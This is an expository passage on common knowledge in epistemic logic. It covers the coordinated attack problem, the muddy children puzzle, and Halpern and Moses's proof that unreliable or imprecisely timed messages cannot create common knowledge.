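For the event T, the equation has two solutions, {M} and the empty set. The empty set is a solution because nobody can know something impossible. No solution contains a numbered outcome. If *n* were the lowest number in X, one general could not tell *n* from the outcome just before it (N, if *n* is 0), which is outside X, and so would not know X at *n*. Common knowledge is the *greatest* fixed point, the solution that contains all the others, which here is {M}. Without "greatest", the empty set would also qualify, and the definition would not settle whether the generals have common knowledge even after they meet. The definition goes back to an informal idea of Gilbert Harman's from 1977, which Jon Barwise made precise in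 1988.

The greatest fixed point always equals the infinite list in models built from cells. If X solves the equation, then everyone knows both *p* and X throughout X. So everyone there also knows that everyone knows *p*, and so on, which places X inside every E^k(*p*). Conversely, C(*p*) is itself a solution, because a general who knows each event on an infinite list also knows that they all hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the equivalence for knowledge that obeys S5. It also reports that Barwise considered the fixed-point definition more general and gave examples in which people satisfy every level on the list without reaching a fixed point.

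A third definition uses the links between outcomes. One outcome is *reachable* from another if finitely many steps connect them, each between two outcomes in the same cell of one of the generals. Then *p* is common knowledge at an outcome if *p* holds at every outcome reachable from it. T is common knowledge at M, because only M is reachable from M and T holds there. T is not common knowledge at outcome 3, because N is reachable from 3 through 2, 1 and 0, and T fails at N. According to van Ditmarsch and colleagues, the computer scientist John McCarthy used this idea almost in passing in the early 1970s, in an unpublished note on two logical puzzles.

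The chapter *A Model for Knowledge* in Fagin and colleagues' *Reasoning About Knowledge* proves that E^k(*p*) holds at an outcome exactly when *p* holds at every outcome reachable in *k* steps, where a step may stay in place. Each additional "everyone knows" therefore extends the condition by one step, and common knowledge requires *p* to hold at every outcome reachable in any finite number of steps.

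| Outcome | Highest level of mutual knowledge that A sent the plan | Shortest chain to N |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none (only A knows) | 0 —B— N |
| 1 | 1 | 1 —A— 0 —B— N |
| 2 | 2 | 2 —B— 1 —A— 0 —B— N |
| 3 | 3 | 3 —A— 2 —B— 1 —A— 0 —B— N |

Aumann (1976) gave the fourth definition in *Agreeing to Disagree*. A *coarsening* of a partition merges some of its cells, and a common coarsening of the generals' partitions is a coarsening of both A's and B's. The *finest* common coarsening merges no more than it has to. An event is common knowledge at an outcome if it contains the whole cell of the finest common coarsening in which that outcome lies.

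With M included, the merged cells are {M} and {N, 0, 1, 2, …}. The second forms because B's cell {N, 0} joins N to 0, A's cell {0, 1} joins 0 to 1, and so on. Without M, a single merged cell contains every outcome, so the generals have common knowledge only of what holds in every outcome, for instance that no message arrives unless the one before it did.

Aumann showed that this agrees with the ordinary description. A knows *p* if *p* contains A's cell. A knows that B knows *p* if *p* contains every one of B's cells that overlaps A's cell. Each further "knows" requires *p* to contain as well the other person's cells that overlap those already included. Repeating this step forever collects exactly the reachable outcomes, which make up the merged cell.

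Aumann needed the definition for a theorem about two people who start with the same probabilities and then learn different things. If their new probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Aumann used an example with four outcomes to show that the probabilities can differ if each person merely knows the other's.

Van Ditmarsch and colleagues point out that the sociologist Morris Friedell analyzed common knowledge before either Aumann or David Lewis. Economists have often credited Aumann with the first formal analysis, and philosophers have often credited Lewis for his 1969 book *Convention*. Friedell wrote a technical report on the subject in 1967 and published it two years later. *On the structure of shared awareness* (Friedell, 1969) treats sentences of the form "A thinks B thinks …" algebraically, with an operator for each person's beliefs.

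Lewis gave a finite set of conditions that generates the infinite series. They require a *basis*, a state of affairs that meets three conditions: everyone has reason to believe that it holds, it indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe this, and it indicates *p* to everyone. Lewis also assumed that people know they share the same standards of reasoning and background information. His levels consist of reasons to believe, which people may have without thinking them through. He later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate because his definition does not ensure that what people commonly have reason to believe is true.

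### An outcome that both generals have ruled out

Both generals have ruled out N at outcome 1 and every later outcome. Even so, N alone prevents common knowledge of S, however many messages arrive, because it is the only outcome at which S is false.

On a night with four deliveries, B sent the fourth message and cannot rule out that it was lost. If it had been lost, A could not rule out that the third was lost too. If the third had been lost, B could not rule out that the second was lost, and if the second had been lost, A could not rule out that the first was lost. If the first had been lost, B could not rule out that A never had a plan. The chain reaches N in five steps.

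Both generals are certain on this night that A sent the plan, and each knows that the other is certain. Each step of the chain leads to a situation that one general could not rule out if he were in a situation that the other could not rule out. A's links are transitive, and so are B's, but a link of A's followed by a link of B's need not be a link for either of them. N can therefore be at the end of the chain even though neither general considers it possible. The chain is just as long however unlikely each step is, even if the enemy catches only one messenger in a million.

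The model has to keep N even when both generals have ruled it out. If N were deleted, S would hold at every remaining outcome, and the sending of the plan would be common knowledge on every night, including a night on which the first messenger is caught and B has heard nothing. Whether sensible people should let so remote an outcome affect what they do is disputed.

### Two muddy children

For some tasks a finite level of mutual knowledge is enough. The standard example is the puzzle of the muddy children. Two children, Alice and Bob, both have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father tells them, "At least one of you has mud on your forehead." He then asks repeatedly whether either of them can tell if their own forehead is muddy. Both children are truthful and reason perfectly, and they answer at the same time. Both say no to the first question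 and yes to the second.

The puzzle is that the father seems to tell them nothing new, since each can already see a muddy forehead. The four possible outcomes are that both are muddy, only Alice is, only Bob is, or neither is. Before the father speaks, the children's cells are:

- Alice: {both, only Bob}, {only Alice, neither}
- Bob: {both, only Alice}, {only Bob, neither}

Let *m* be the event that at least one of them is muddy. Alice knows *m* when she can see mud on Bob, and Bob knows *m* when he can see mud on Alice, so E(*m*) contains only the outcome in which both are muddy. But in that outcome Alice cannot rule out that only Bob is muddy, in which case Bob would see a clean face and not know *m*. So E^2(*m*) is empty, and when both children are muddy they have the first level of mutual knowledge of *m* but not the second.

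The missing level matters because, without the father's statement, both would keep answering no forever. Alice would learn nothing from Bob's no, because he would also have said no if he had seen that her face was clean. In that case, he would not have known whether anyone was muddy.

The father's statement rules out "neither". If only Bob were muddy, he would see that Alice is clean and say yes at once. When he says no, Alice can rule out "only Bob", so she knows that she is muddy too. Bob reasons the same way from her answer. Halpern and Moses show that with *k* muddy children, the group starts at level *k* − 1 of mutual knowledge and needs level *k*, and the muddy children answer yes to the *k*th question.

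Alice's reasoning uses only the fact that she knows that Bob knows *m*, so the father could have spoken to each child privately. Telling each child only that at least one of them was muddy would not help, since both can already see that. But if he also told Alice that he had told Bob, and told Bob that he had told Alice, each would know that the other knows *m*, and two rounds of questions would be enough. Speaking openly gives them common knowledge of *m*, which is more than they need.

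The generals can reach any finite level of mutual knowledge if enough messengers get through, but no finite level is enough to guarantee a joint attack. Halpern and Moses use this contrast to refute the suggestion that whenever common knowledge makes an action possible, some finite level would also be enough.

### What a public announcement does

An announcement that everyone hears together removes outcomes from the list for everyone at once. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues describe announcing *p* as deleting every outcome in which *p* is false. No chain of any length can then lead to such an outcome, so *p* usually becomes common knowledge. There are exceptions, because an announcement can make itself false. If A announces "I have a plan and B doesn't know it", B then knows that A has a plan, so the full statement is no longer true and cannot become common knowledge.

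A private message splits cells only in the recipient's partition. When B receives the plan, B can tell outcome 1 from outcome 0, but A still cannot, so the two remain linked. When the acknowledgement arrives, A can tell 2 from 1, but B cannot, so these are linked too. Each delivery moves the generals one step further from N, but a chain of links still leads back to it.

Whispers can add levels in the same way. Lederman's *Common Knowledge* (2017) discusses Daniel Greco's series of cases in which students win ten dollars each if they all write down the name of the same US state, other than the one they are in. If the professor tells the whole class that she grew up in Maine, Maine is the obvious choice. Suppose instead that she whispers it to each student, saying that she is telling nobody else. They then all know it, but none of them knows that the others do. If she whispers that she is telling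 everyone, but that only the listener knows this, they have the second level of mutual knowledge but not the third. She can reach any finite level with a more complicated whisper, but the next level will always be missing.

Halpern and Moses explain more generally why it matters that everyone hears together. Suppose *p* is not common knowledge at 11:00 but is at 11:01. At 11:01, both generals know that *p* is common knowledge. If A's history had not changed during that minute, A would already have known this at 11:00, and since whatever A knows is true, *p* would already have been common knowledge. The same holds for B. So both histories must change by the time *p* becomes common knowledge, but a messenger's arrival by itself changes only the history of the general he reaches. *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems* (2011) makes the related point that a new fact becomes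 common knowledge only through a single event that everyone can become aware of at the same time.

Lewis's conditions draw the same distinction. The father's speaking to both children is a basis for common knowledge, because each child who hears him can tell that the other hears him too. The arrival of B's acknowledgement is not a basis. Both generals know of the arrival at outcome 3, but A would also know of it at outcome 2, where B does not, so A's knowledge of the arrival does not indicate to A that B knows of it.

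To create common knowledge, the father's announcement also requires the children to have common knowledge already that both are listening, can hear, and understand what he says. If Alice thought Bob might be daydreaming, she would not know whether he had taken in the announcement, so its content would not become common knowledge.

Private signals can create common knowledge, as a public announcement does, if the recipients already have common knowledge that they receive the signals together. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues take an example from the philosopher Jane Heal, in which two people on either side of a screen repeatedly choose from the same set of options. Whenever their choices match, each receives a private notice of a reward. They have common knowledge that neither ever receives a notice without the other, so the first notice makes the match common knowledge, and both can then keep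 to the winning choice. Similarly, if the generals had common knowledge that a beacon was always visible from both camps or from neither, seeing it lit once would give them common knowledge of the signal.

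## The impossibility theorem and its premises

The generals can communicate only by messenger, and Halpern and Moses prove in two steps that this is not enough to guarantee a joint attack. They first show that generals who follow a correct protocol have common knowledge of the attack whenever they attack (Proposition 4). They then show that messages cannot create common knowledge when communication is not guaranteed (Theorem 5). Proposition 4 depends on assumptions about the generals and their task, while Theorem 5 depends mainly on an assumption about how they communicate.

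### Why the generals need common knowledge to attack

A protocol is *correct* if, in every run, the generals attack at the same time or not at all, and neither attacks if no message arrives. Let J be the event that both generals are attacking. J is a set of points, since the generals may be attacking at dawn but not at midnight in the same run. Halpern and Moses argue as follows.

1. Suppose both generals are attacking at some point, and consider any other point where A has the same history. A is attacking there too, because the protocol is deterministic.
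2. B is also attacking at that other point, because the protocol is correct in every run and so never lets A attack alone.
3. J therefore holds at every point that A cannot distinguish from the original one, which means that A knows J. Here the premise is that a general's knowledge depends on the complete history, which also determines what the general does.
4. The same reasoning applies to B. Wherever J holds, then, both generals know that it holds, or J ⊆ E(J).
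5. By the *induction rule*, J ⊆ C(J). Whenever the generals attack, they have common knowledge that they are attacking.

The induction rule holds for any events X and Y:

if X ⊆ E(X ∩ Y), then X ⊆ C(Y).

The reasoning is the same as for fixed points. Wherever X holds, everyone knows X, and so knows whatever is true throughout X. Since everyone knows Y throughout X, everyone also knows that everyone knows Y, and repeating this step gives every higher level. In the generals' case, X and Y are both J.

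If A knows J wherever J holds, then J is a union of cells of A's partition. If B also knows J wherever it holds, then J is a union of cells of B's partition too. Neither general's links then lead out of J, so no chain of links does. Halpern and Moses informally call such an event "public".

### What each premise does

The generals would most like to relax the premise that the protocol is correct in every run, but Step 2 depends on it. For example, A could announce the attack and then attack regardless, while B attacks only if the announcement arrives. If it arrives, both attack, and B knows that both are attacking. A does not know this, because A would have the same history if the enemy had caught the messenger, in which case A would attack alone. The generals therefore attack together without even the first level of mutual knowledge that they are doing so. Step 2 fails even in this successful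 run because the protocol allows another run in which A attacks alone.

The proof can be adapted to protocols that are not deterministic, so tossing coins does not help generals who need a guarantee that they will make the same decision. The proof requires A's history to determine A's action. This would fail if A tossed a coin at dawn to decide whether to attack and the history left out the toss, because A could then have the same history at two points and attack at only one of them. Halpern and Moses avoid this by including coin tosses in the history when a protocol uses them. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum study a version with random choices that does have a solution, but only because it allows a small probability that the parties decide differently.

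The premise about complete histories ensures that the generals' knowledge is based on at least as much information as their actions are. Suppose B attacks if and only if exactly two messages have arrived, but we define B's knowledge by whether any message has arrived. One of B's cells then includes both points where B attacks and points where B does not, so B can attack without knowing it. This ignorance would result from a poor definition and would not be evidence about what the generals can do.

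Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, reduces what the proof needs to a single condition, that the actions be *conscious*. An action is conscious if the agent's local state determines whether the agent performs it. Every action is conscious for an agent who follows a deterministic protocol and can act at every moment. The local state need not contain the agent's complete history, only whatever the agent uses to decide.

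### Everything the attack presupposes

Moses also shows that Proposition 4 is a special case of a broader principle. If a condition must hold whenever an agent performs a conscious action, the agent must know that it holds when acting. Suppose a bank designs its cash machines to pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. Alice has plenty, but the machine refuses her because it has lost its connection to the bank and can't check her balance. Although the bank's rule concerns only her balance, a machine that paid her without knowing it would, in some other run, pay a customer without enough money.

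Suppose that two actions can only happen together, like the attacks of the two generals. Any condition for A's attack is also a condition for B's, because B never attacks without A. By the principle, B must know that the condition holds. B's knowledge is then also a condition for B's attack, and therefore for A's, so A must know that B knows it. Repeating these two steps gives every further level of knowledge. Moses concludes that agents who act together must have common knowledge of every condition that any of their actions requires. If the generals may attack only after a message has arrived, for example, they need common knowledge that one has arrived, as well as common knowledge of the attack.

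In some tasks, this common knowledge is sufficient as well as necessary. In the *firing squad* problem, the members of a group must all fire at the same moment, and only after one of them has received a "go" message. To do so, they need common knowledge that the message has come. They all gain it at the same moment, so each can fire immediately. Moses shows that no correct protocol lets them fire earlier.

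Every level of nested knowledge is necessary because the agents must act at the same time. If three agents only have to act in a fixed order, and the first may act only if some lasting condition holds, then the third must know that the second knows that the first knows the condition holds. Moses proves that a sequence of any length requires one level of nested knowledge for each agent.

### Communication that is not guaranteed

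Theorem 5 covers systems in which messages may fail to arrive in arbitrary ways, whatever else happens. Halpern and Moses found a complete definition of this idea cumbersome, so they assume only two conditions, NG1 and NG2, that any reasonable definition would have to satisfy. This weaker assumption makes the theorem stronger.

General *i*'s history at time *t* in run *r*, written h_i(*r*, *t*), leaves out any message that *i* sends or receives at *t* itself. A run *r′* *extends* the point (*r*, *t*) if both generals have the same histories in *r′* as in *r* at every time up to *t*. The conditions compare only runs with the same starting information and the same clock readings.

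- **NG1.** From any moment on, all further messages may fail to arrive. For every run *r* and time *t*, there is a run *r′* that extends (*r*, *t*) and in which nobody receives a message at any time *u* ≥ *t*.
- **NG2.** A general who hears nothing cannot rule out that the other general has heard nothing either. If *i* receives no message in *r* between *t′* and *t*, then there is a run *r′* that extends (*r*, *t′*), in which h_i(*r′*, *u*) = h_i(*r*, *u*) for all *u* ≤ *t*, and in which the other general receives no message at any time *u* with *t′* ≤ *u* < *t*.

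NG2 can fail even in a system where messages get lost. Suppose the enemy always releases a captured messenger, and he is back in his own camp within an hour of his capture. A sends the plan at ten. The messenger either reaches B by eleven and stays there, or is caught on the way and is back with A by midnight. So at midnight A knows whether B has the plan, because the messenger will have returned if and only if he failed to reach B. If B has the plan, B knows that A knows this, and so on, so they have common knowledge that it arrived.

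### Why messages cannot create common knowledge

Let *r* be any run, and let *r⁻* be a run with the same starting information and clock readings in which nobody receives a message before time *t*. Theorem 5 is that, for every event *p*,

(*r*, *t*) ∈ C(*p*) if and only if (*r⁻*, *t*) ∈ C(*p*).

The generals have common knowledge of *p* at time *t* only if they would have had it at that time without any communication.

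The proof relies on the lemma that if either general has the same history at two points, then *p* is common knowledge at both points or at neither. This holds because a general who shares common knowledge of *p* knows that *p* is common knowledge, and what generals know depends only on their own history. For the same reason, both histories must change when a new fact becomes common knowledge.

For this theorem, Halpern and Moses define common knowledge by the equation C(*p*) = E(*p* ∩ C(*p*)) rather than by the infinite list of levels, so the lemma holds even for generals who draw no conclusions from what they know.

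The theorem follows by induction on the number of messages that arrive in *r* before *t*. Suppose first that none arrives. Then A has the same starting information and clock readings in *r* and *r⁻*, and has received nothing in either. A has also sent the same messages in both, because the protocol is deterministic. So A has the same history at time *t* in both runs, and the lemma gives the result.

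Now suppose that the theorem holds for runs with at most *k* deliveries before *t*, and that *r* has *k* + 1. Let *t′* be the time of the last delivery, *j* the general who receives it, and *i* the other general. Since *i* receives nothing between *t′* and *t*, by NG2 there is a run *r′* in which *i* has the same history up to *t* as in *r*, but *j* receives nothing from *t′* on. At most *k* messages arrive in *r′* before *t*, so by assumption *p* is common knowledge at *t* in *r′* if and only if it is in *r⁻*. By the lemma, applied to *i*, *p* is common knowledge at *t* in *r* if and only if it is in *r′*, and therefore if and only if it is in *r⁻*.

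### A night with two deliveries

Suppose A sends the plan at ten and B receives it at eleven. B's acknowledgement reaches A at midnight. A sends a third message, which the enemy intercepts, and nothing else arrives before dawn. Call this run *r*₂, since two messages arrive in it.

A received the last message, at midnight, so *i* is B, who hears nothing between midnight and dawn. By NG2, there is a run *r*₁ that matches the original run until midnight, in which A receives nothing from midnight on and B's history is the same until dawn. If A sends a rider in *r*₁ to ask what happened to the acknowledgement, the rider does not reach B.

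The only message that arrives in *r*₁ is the plan, which B receives at eleven. A receives no messages all night, so by NG2, with *i* = A, there is a run *r*₀ in which A's history is the same until dawn but B receives nothing.

| Run | Messages that arrive | General with the same history at dawn as in the run above |
|---|---|---|
| *r*₂ | plan, acknowledgement | |
| *r*₁ | plan | B |
| *r*₀ | none | A |

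By the lemma, whatever is common knowledge at dawn in *r*₂ is common knowledge at dawn in *r*₁, and so in *r*₀. The plan does not arrive in *r*₀, so its arrival is not common knowledge there, and therefore not in *r*₂ either. A does send the plan in *r*₀, but B hears nothing and cannot rule out that A never had a plan. So it is not common knowledge in *r*₀ that A sent the plan, and therefore not in *r*₂ either, although in *r*₂ both generals know that A sent it and each knows that the other knows.

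### Why a correct protocol never leads to an attack

The impossibility result follows as Corollary 6 in Halpern and Moses's paper. Suppose the generals follow a correct protocol. In a run where no message arrives, neither attacks, so J is false and cannot be common knowledge. By Theorem 5, J is not common knowledge in any other run either. But by Proposition 4, J would be common knowledge if they were attacking. So they never attack together, and since a correct protocol never lets one attack alone, neither general ever attacks.

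Halpern (2018), in *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory*, gives a version of the theorem based on message arrival. He assumes that the environment can delay all of one agent's incoming messages for any length of time without any other agent being able to tell. Agents can then never have common knowledge that any message has arrived. The generals have no initial plan to attack, so they may attack only after a message arrives. By Moses's theorem, they would therefore need common knowledge of an arrival, which they cannot have.

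Both versions rely on the rule against attacking in silence. Without it, J could be common knowledge in *r⁻*, and Theorem 5 would then allow it to be common knowledge in every run with the same start. This happens when the generals agree the day before to attack at dawn regardless. Halpern compares the rule to a clause in the Byzantine generals problem that rules out armies that always attack or always retreat.

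The proof of Theorem 5 never uses NG1. Applying NG2 repeatedly gives the runs without deliveries that Corollary 6 needs, as on the night with two deliveries. The theorem therefore also applies when messages always arrive but may be late by any amount of time, as Halpern and Moses point out.

### What the generals can still achieve

Theorem 5 allows the generals to gain common knowledge as the night goes on. If they share a clock that both can always see, then at five o'clock they have common knowledge that it is five o'clock, which they did not have at four. This is consistent with the theorem because they would have had the same common knowledge at five if no message had arrived. Halpern and Moses remark that essentially only the possibility of such a clock stops them from concluding that no fact ever newly becomes common knowledge.

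The clock does not help the generals attack, because A would still have to send B a message giving the hour, and they cannot have common knowledge that the message arrived.

Because Theorem 5 is an "if and only if" statement, it also limits what the generals can learn from silence. Suppose the enemy catches every messenger, and let *p* be the event that no message has arrived. If *p* were common knowledge at dawn, it would also have been common knowledge at dawn if the night had started the same way but the plan had got through. But *p* would then be false, so nobody could know it. The generals therefore cannot have common knowledge even that communication has failed completely. In the handshake, A has sent the plan and heard nothing back, so A cannot tell whether B has it.

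The generals can still reach high finite levels of mutual knowledge, since each delivery in the handshake adds one. The proof of Theorem 5 does not apply to these levels because the lemma fails for them. For example, the second level of mutual knowledge that A sent the plan holds from outcome 2 onward but not at outcome 1, even though B has the same history at outcomes 1 and 2. Removing a delivery can therefore remove a finite level of mutual knowledge, but it can never remove common knowledge.

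Corollary 6 also does not rule out a protocol that is not correct but under which the generals attack together on most nights. Only the requirement of a guarantee in every run prevents them from attacking, and Halpern and Moses think that real generals could probably manage with a weaker one.

Halpern nevertheless defends the demand for a guarantee on practical grounds. Engineers often cannot say how likely a message is to get lost, because one common cause is network congestion, whose probability is extremely hard to estimate. A protocol that works whatever the enemy does needs no such estimate. This gives engineers a good reason to want a guarantee, but it does not show that two commanders who know the valley well should stay in camp without one. Proposition 4 assumes a correct protocol and has no premise about rationality. Lederman rejects the corresponding claim that rational generals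 attack only if they have common belief that they will.

### How this proof relates to the argument from the last message

The argument from the last message also removed deliveries one at a time, relying on the fact that the sender of the last message cannot tell whether it arrived. NG2 states this fact as a condition on runs, and applying it gives the same chain of runs. The earlier argument showed that if the generals attack in one run, they also attack in the next, because a general who cannot tell two runs apart attacks in both, and the other general must join in. The proof of Theorem 5 instead uses the lemma to show that common knowledge carries over from each run to the next.

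The event J and the event C(*p*), for any *p*, can both pass along the chain because each consists of whole cells of both generals. If an event X has this property, then E(X) = X, and therefore C(X) = X. Theorem 5 thus amounts to the claim that such an event can hold at a given time after messages have arrived only if it would also have held at that time without them. The argument from the last message proves this only for J.

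Corollary 6 alone therefore doesn't require the concept of common knowledge, and the earlier argument for it is shorter. Theorem 5 has the advantage of covering every other fact and every group of two or more agents. For example, in a firing squad whose members communicate by unreliable messages, one member may start the night with a "go". If no message arrives, the others cannot tell whether there was a "go", so the group does not have common knowledge of it. Theorem 5 then implies that they never will, and Moses's theorem implies that they can never fire, so the proof doesn't need a new induction about firing.

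Fagin and colleagues show that common knowledge and joint action are linked in both directions. Suppose each member of a group has an event of their own that their local state always reflects, and these events always hold at the same times. Whenever the events hold, the members have common knowledge that they do. Two people shaking hands are an example, since neither can be shaking hands without the other. Conversely, for any fact, the members all begin to know at the same moment that it is common knowledge. Replacing the attack with a different joint action therefore cannot help the generals, because any action they can only perform together also requires common knowledge.

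Halpern thinks the proof's main advantage is that it explains why the generals fail. They need common knowledge to coordinate, and they cannot get it through unreliable messengers. Because these are separate results, we can also see what different remedies would do. Making the messengers reliable removes a premise of Theorem 5, while accepting some risk of a lone attack removes a premise of Proposition 4.

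### When knowledge requires evidence

In all these proofs, the generals lack common knowledge because some chain of links leads to an outcome where the fact is false. Bucheli, Kuznets and Studer (2010), in *Explicit Evidence Systems with Common Knowledge*, analyse the generals in a *justification logic*, where they can lack it for a different reason. Justification logic replaces "*i* knows *p*" with [*t*]_i *p*, read as "*t* is *i*'s evidence for *p*". If *t* is A's evidence that *p* implies *q*, and *s* is A's evidence for *p*, then the combined evidence *t* · *s* is A's evidence for *q*.

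Evidence for common knowledge needs more care, because common knowledge has infinitely many levels. One can think of it as an infinite list, with evidence that everyone knows *p*, evidence that everyone knows that everyone knows *p*, and so on. Bucheli and colleagues represent such a list by a finite expression, using an axiom that corresponds to the induction rule:

*p* ∧ [*t*]_C(*p* → [*s*]_E *p*) → [ind(*t*, *s*)]_C *p*.

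Here the subscript E marks evidence that everyone has, and C marks evidence for common knowledge. Suppose *p* is true, and *t* is evidence for common knowledge that whenever *p* is true, everyone has evidence *s* for it. Then ind(*t*, *s*), built from *t* and *s*, is evidence for common knowledge of *p*.

Let *att* mean that the generals attack, and *del* that the message with the time of the attack has arrived. Bucheli and colleagues assume that the generals have common knowledge of two rules, with evidence for each. They attack only if both know that they are attacking, which gives [*t*]_C(*att* → [*s*]_E *att*). They also attack only if the message has arrived, which gives [*r*]_C(*att* → *del*). The axiom leads from the first of these to *att* → [ind(*t*, *s*)]_C *att*. Combining this with *r* gives

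*att* → [*r* · ind(*t*, *s*)]_C *del*.

So if the generals attack, there must be evidence for common knowledge that the message arrived. This is the counterpart of Proposition 4, but Bucheli and colleagues assume common knowledge of the rule that the generals attack only if both know it. Halpern and Moses derive this common knowledge from the correctness of the protocol and the way histories determine actions.

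The messages themselves serve as evidence. The plan, *m*₁, is B's evidence that it arrived, so [*m*₁]_B *del*. B's acknowledgement, *m*₂, is A's evidence that B has this evidence, so [*m*₂]_A [*m*₁]_B *del*. Bucheli and colleagues give two models in which both messages arrive and the generals still lack common knowledge of *del*. One has four worlds, and the familiar chain, here with three links, leads from the actual world to a world where the message did not arrive.

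The other model has only one world, in which the message arrived, and neither general considers anything else possible. In an ordinary model with a single world, whatever is true is common knowledge, because no link leads anywhere else. Here the generals have only the evidence from the two messages and whatever follows from it by the rules of the logic, and none of this is evidence for common knowledge of *del*. To prove this, Bucheli and colleagues show that erasing the evidence from any theorem of their logic leaves a theorem of the ordinary logic of common knowledge. If the two messages were enough, erasing the evidence would leave "if B knows *del*, and A knows that B knows it, then *del* is common knowledge", which is not a theorem of the ordinary logic. Further acknowledgements would fail for the same reason, since no finite number of levels of knowledge implies common knowledge.

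In an ordinary model, the generals gain common knowledge of the plan if we delete the remote outcome in which A never had one. In justification logic, they still lack common knowledge even if we delete every such outcome, because no message they have received is evidence for it.

The same logic can describe failures that occur even when the messenger arrives. If B's acknowledgement reaches A without B's signature, A may not accept it as evidence that B has the plan. A then fails to gain even the next level of knowledge.

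## Uncertain delivery times and weaker forms of common knowledge

Even if the enemy never catches a messenger, the generals may be unable to gain common knowledge of the plan, because they may not know how long a messenger takes. Halpern and Moses prove this first for messages that can be late by any amount. They keep the condition NG2, that a general who hears nothing cannot rule out that the other has heard nothing either. But they replace NG1, under which messages may stop arriving for good, with a weaker condition:

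- **NG1′.** Messages may fail to arrive for any length of time. For every run *r* and all times *t* ≤ *u*, there is a run that extends (*r*, *t*) and in which nobody receives a message from *t* to *u*.

A system that satisfies NG1′ and NG2 has *unbounded message delivery times*. The proof that messages cannot create common knowledge (Theorem 5) uses only NG2, so the same result holds for these systems (Theorem 7). Guaranteeing that a messenger will eventually arrive therefore doesn't help the generals coordinate an attack if there is no limit on how long he may take.

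### R2 and D2

A limit on the delay does not solve the problem either. In Halpern and Moses's example, processor R2 sends a message *m* to processor D2. It is common knowledge that *m* arrives either at once or exactly ε seconds later. Nothing in *m* shows when R2 sent it.

Suppose that ε is one second and R2 sends *m* at noon.

1. D2 knows that R2 sent *m* as soon as it arrives.
2. R2 has to allow for a slow delivery, so R2 knows that D2 knows only from one second past noon.
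3. D2 cannot tell whether the delivery was slow or fast. If it was fast, R2 has only just sent *m* and needs another second to be sure that it has arrived. So D2 must wait a second after receiving *m* to know that R2 knows that D2 knows.
4. R2 cannot tell when D2's wait began. It may have begun at one second past noon, so R2 can be sure that it is over only at two seconds past noon.

If R2 sends *m* at time *t*_S, then for any *k*, "R2 knows that D2 knows", repeated *k* times, holds only from *t*_S + *k*ε onward. Each repetition adds a delay of ε seconds, and common knowledge requires the statement to hold for every *k*, so R2 and D2 never have common knowledge that R2 sent *m*.

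The chain of indistinguishable runs also shows this. The table gives the chain at one and a half seconds past noon, for a run in which delivery was slow.

| R2 sends *m* | *m* arrives | Who cannot tell this run from the one above |
|---|---|---|
| noon | 1 second past | |
| 1 second past | 1 second past | D2 |
| 1 second past | 2 seconds past | R2 |
| 2 seconds past | 2 seconds past | D2 |

In the last run, R2 has not yet sent *m* at one and a half seconds past noon. The chain grows by two runs for every second they wait, but it always reaches a run in which R2 has not yet sent *m*.

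In the handshake, each new level of knowledge requires another delivery. R2 and D2 reach each new level just by waiting, and the size of ε affects only how fast they do so. If the uncertainty is a nanosecond, they gain a billion repetitions in the first second, but no finite wait gives them the infinitely many repetitions that common knowledge requires.

### Exact delays and timestamps

A delay does not by itself prevent common knowledge. If every message took exactly ε seconds, D2 could work out when R2 sent *m*, and at *t*_S + ε it would be common knowledge that R2 had sent it.

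A timestamp also lets R2 and D2 gain common knowledge that R2 sent the message. Suppose they share a clock, and R2 writes the sending time, *t*_S, on the message. Both know that the message will arrive by *t*_S + ε even if delivery is slow, and both can see when that time comes, so they gain common knowledge at that moment, even though R2 still does not know whether the delivery was fast or slow.

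Without the timestamp, D2 cannot tell when R2 sent *m*, even if both can see a shared clock, so the runs in the table remain indistinguishable.

Fagin and colleagues attribute the difference between these cases to simultaneity. When a new fact becomes common knowledge between R2 and D2, their histories must change at the same instant. An exact delay or a timestamp on a shared clock provides such an instant.

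### Imprecise timing

Both remedies demand perfect timing, which real clocks and real messengers do not provide. Halpern and Moses define a system as having *temporal imprecision* if one participant's experiences could always have come slightly later without anyone noticing. More exactly, take any run *r*, any time *t* and any two participants *i* and *j*. There must be some δ > 0 such that for every smaller delay δ′ there is a run *r′* with

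h_i(*r′*, *t′* + δ′) = h_i(*r*, *t′*) and h_j(*r′*, *t′*) = h_j(*r*, *t′*) for all *t′* < *t*.

In *r′*, everything happens to *i* later by δ′, while *j* has the same history at the same times as before.

Theorem 8 states that in such a system, an event is common knowledge at time *t* of a run if and only if it was common knowledge at time 0 of that run. The proof works backwards through the run *r*. At time *t′*, *j* cannot tell *r* from another run *r′*, and *i* has the same history at *t′* in *r′* as at the slightly earlier time *t′* − δ′ in *r*. These two links connect the point (*r*, *t′*) to (*r*, *t′* − δ′). Repeating this step leads back to time 0, and common knowledge is the same at both ends of any chain of such links.

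Halpern and Moses argue that all practical systems have this property, because it is uncertain exactly when each participant starts and how long, within known limits, each message takes. Suppose B wakes a moment later than in the original run, with a clock that is behind by the same amount. Riders to B take a moment longer, and riders from B a moment less. Everything B does and sees then happens slightly later, but neither general notices any difference.

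Strictly speaking, participants in practical systems never gain common knowledge of anything new, and neither do people. The muddy children do not gain common knowledge of their father's statement, because they do not all take it in at exactly the same instant. Gonczarowski and Moses (2023) point out in *Common Knowledge, Regained* that because internet delays fluctuate, none of the new ideas raised in a video meeting are common knowledge when it ends. Even two people who shake hands on a deal while looking each other in the eye do not have common knowledge of the deal.

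### A paradox, and some weaker forms of coordination

Halpern and Moses argue that agreement and coordinated action require common knowledge, which nobody can gain in practice. They ask whether this is a paradox, since computers and people reach agreements and coordinate all the time, and it seems obvious that the children have common knowledge of what their father said.

Their first reply is that only exactly simultaneous action requires common knowledge. Weaker kinds of coordination require weaker kinds of group knowledge, which they define by changing one part of the fixed-point equation X = E(*p* ∩ X). In place of E, "everyone knows", they use one of the following:

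- E^ε(*p*): within some interval of length ε that contains the present moment, each general knows *p* at some time.
- E^◇(*p*): each general knows *p* at some time during the run.
- E^T(*p*): each general knows *p* when that general's own clock reads *T*.

The greatest fixed point of each new equation is a weaker form of common knowledge.

| Form of common knowledge | Greatest fixed point of | Joint action it supports |
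|---|---|---|
| within an interval, C^ε | X = E^ε(*p* ∩ X) | both act within ε of each other |
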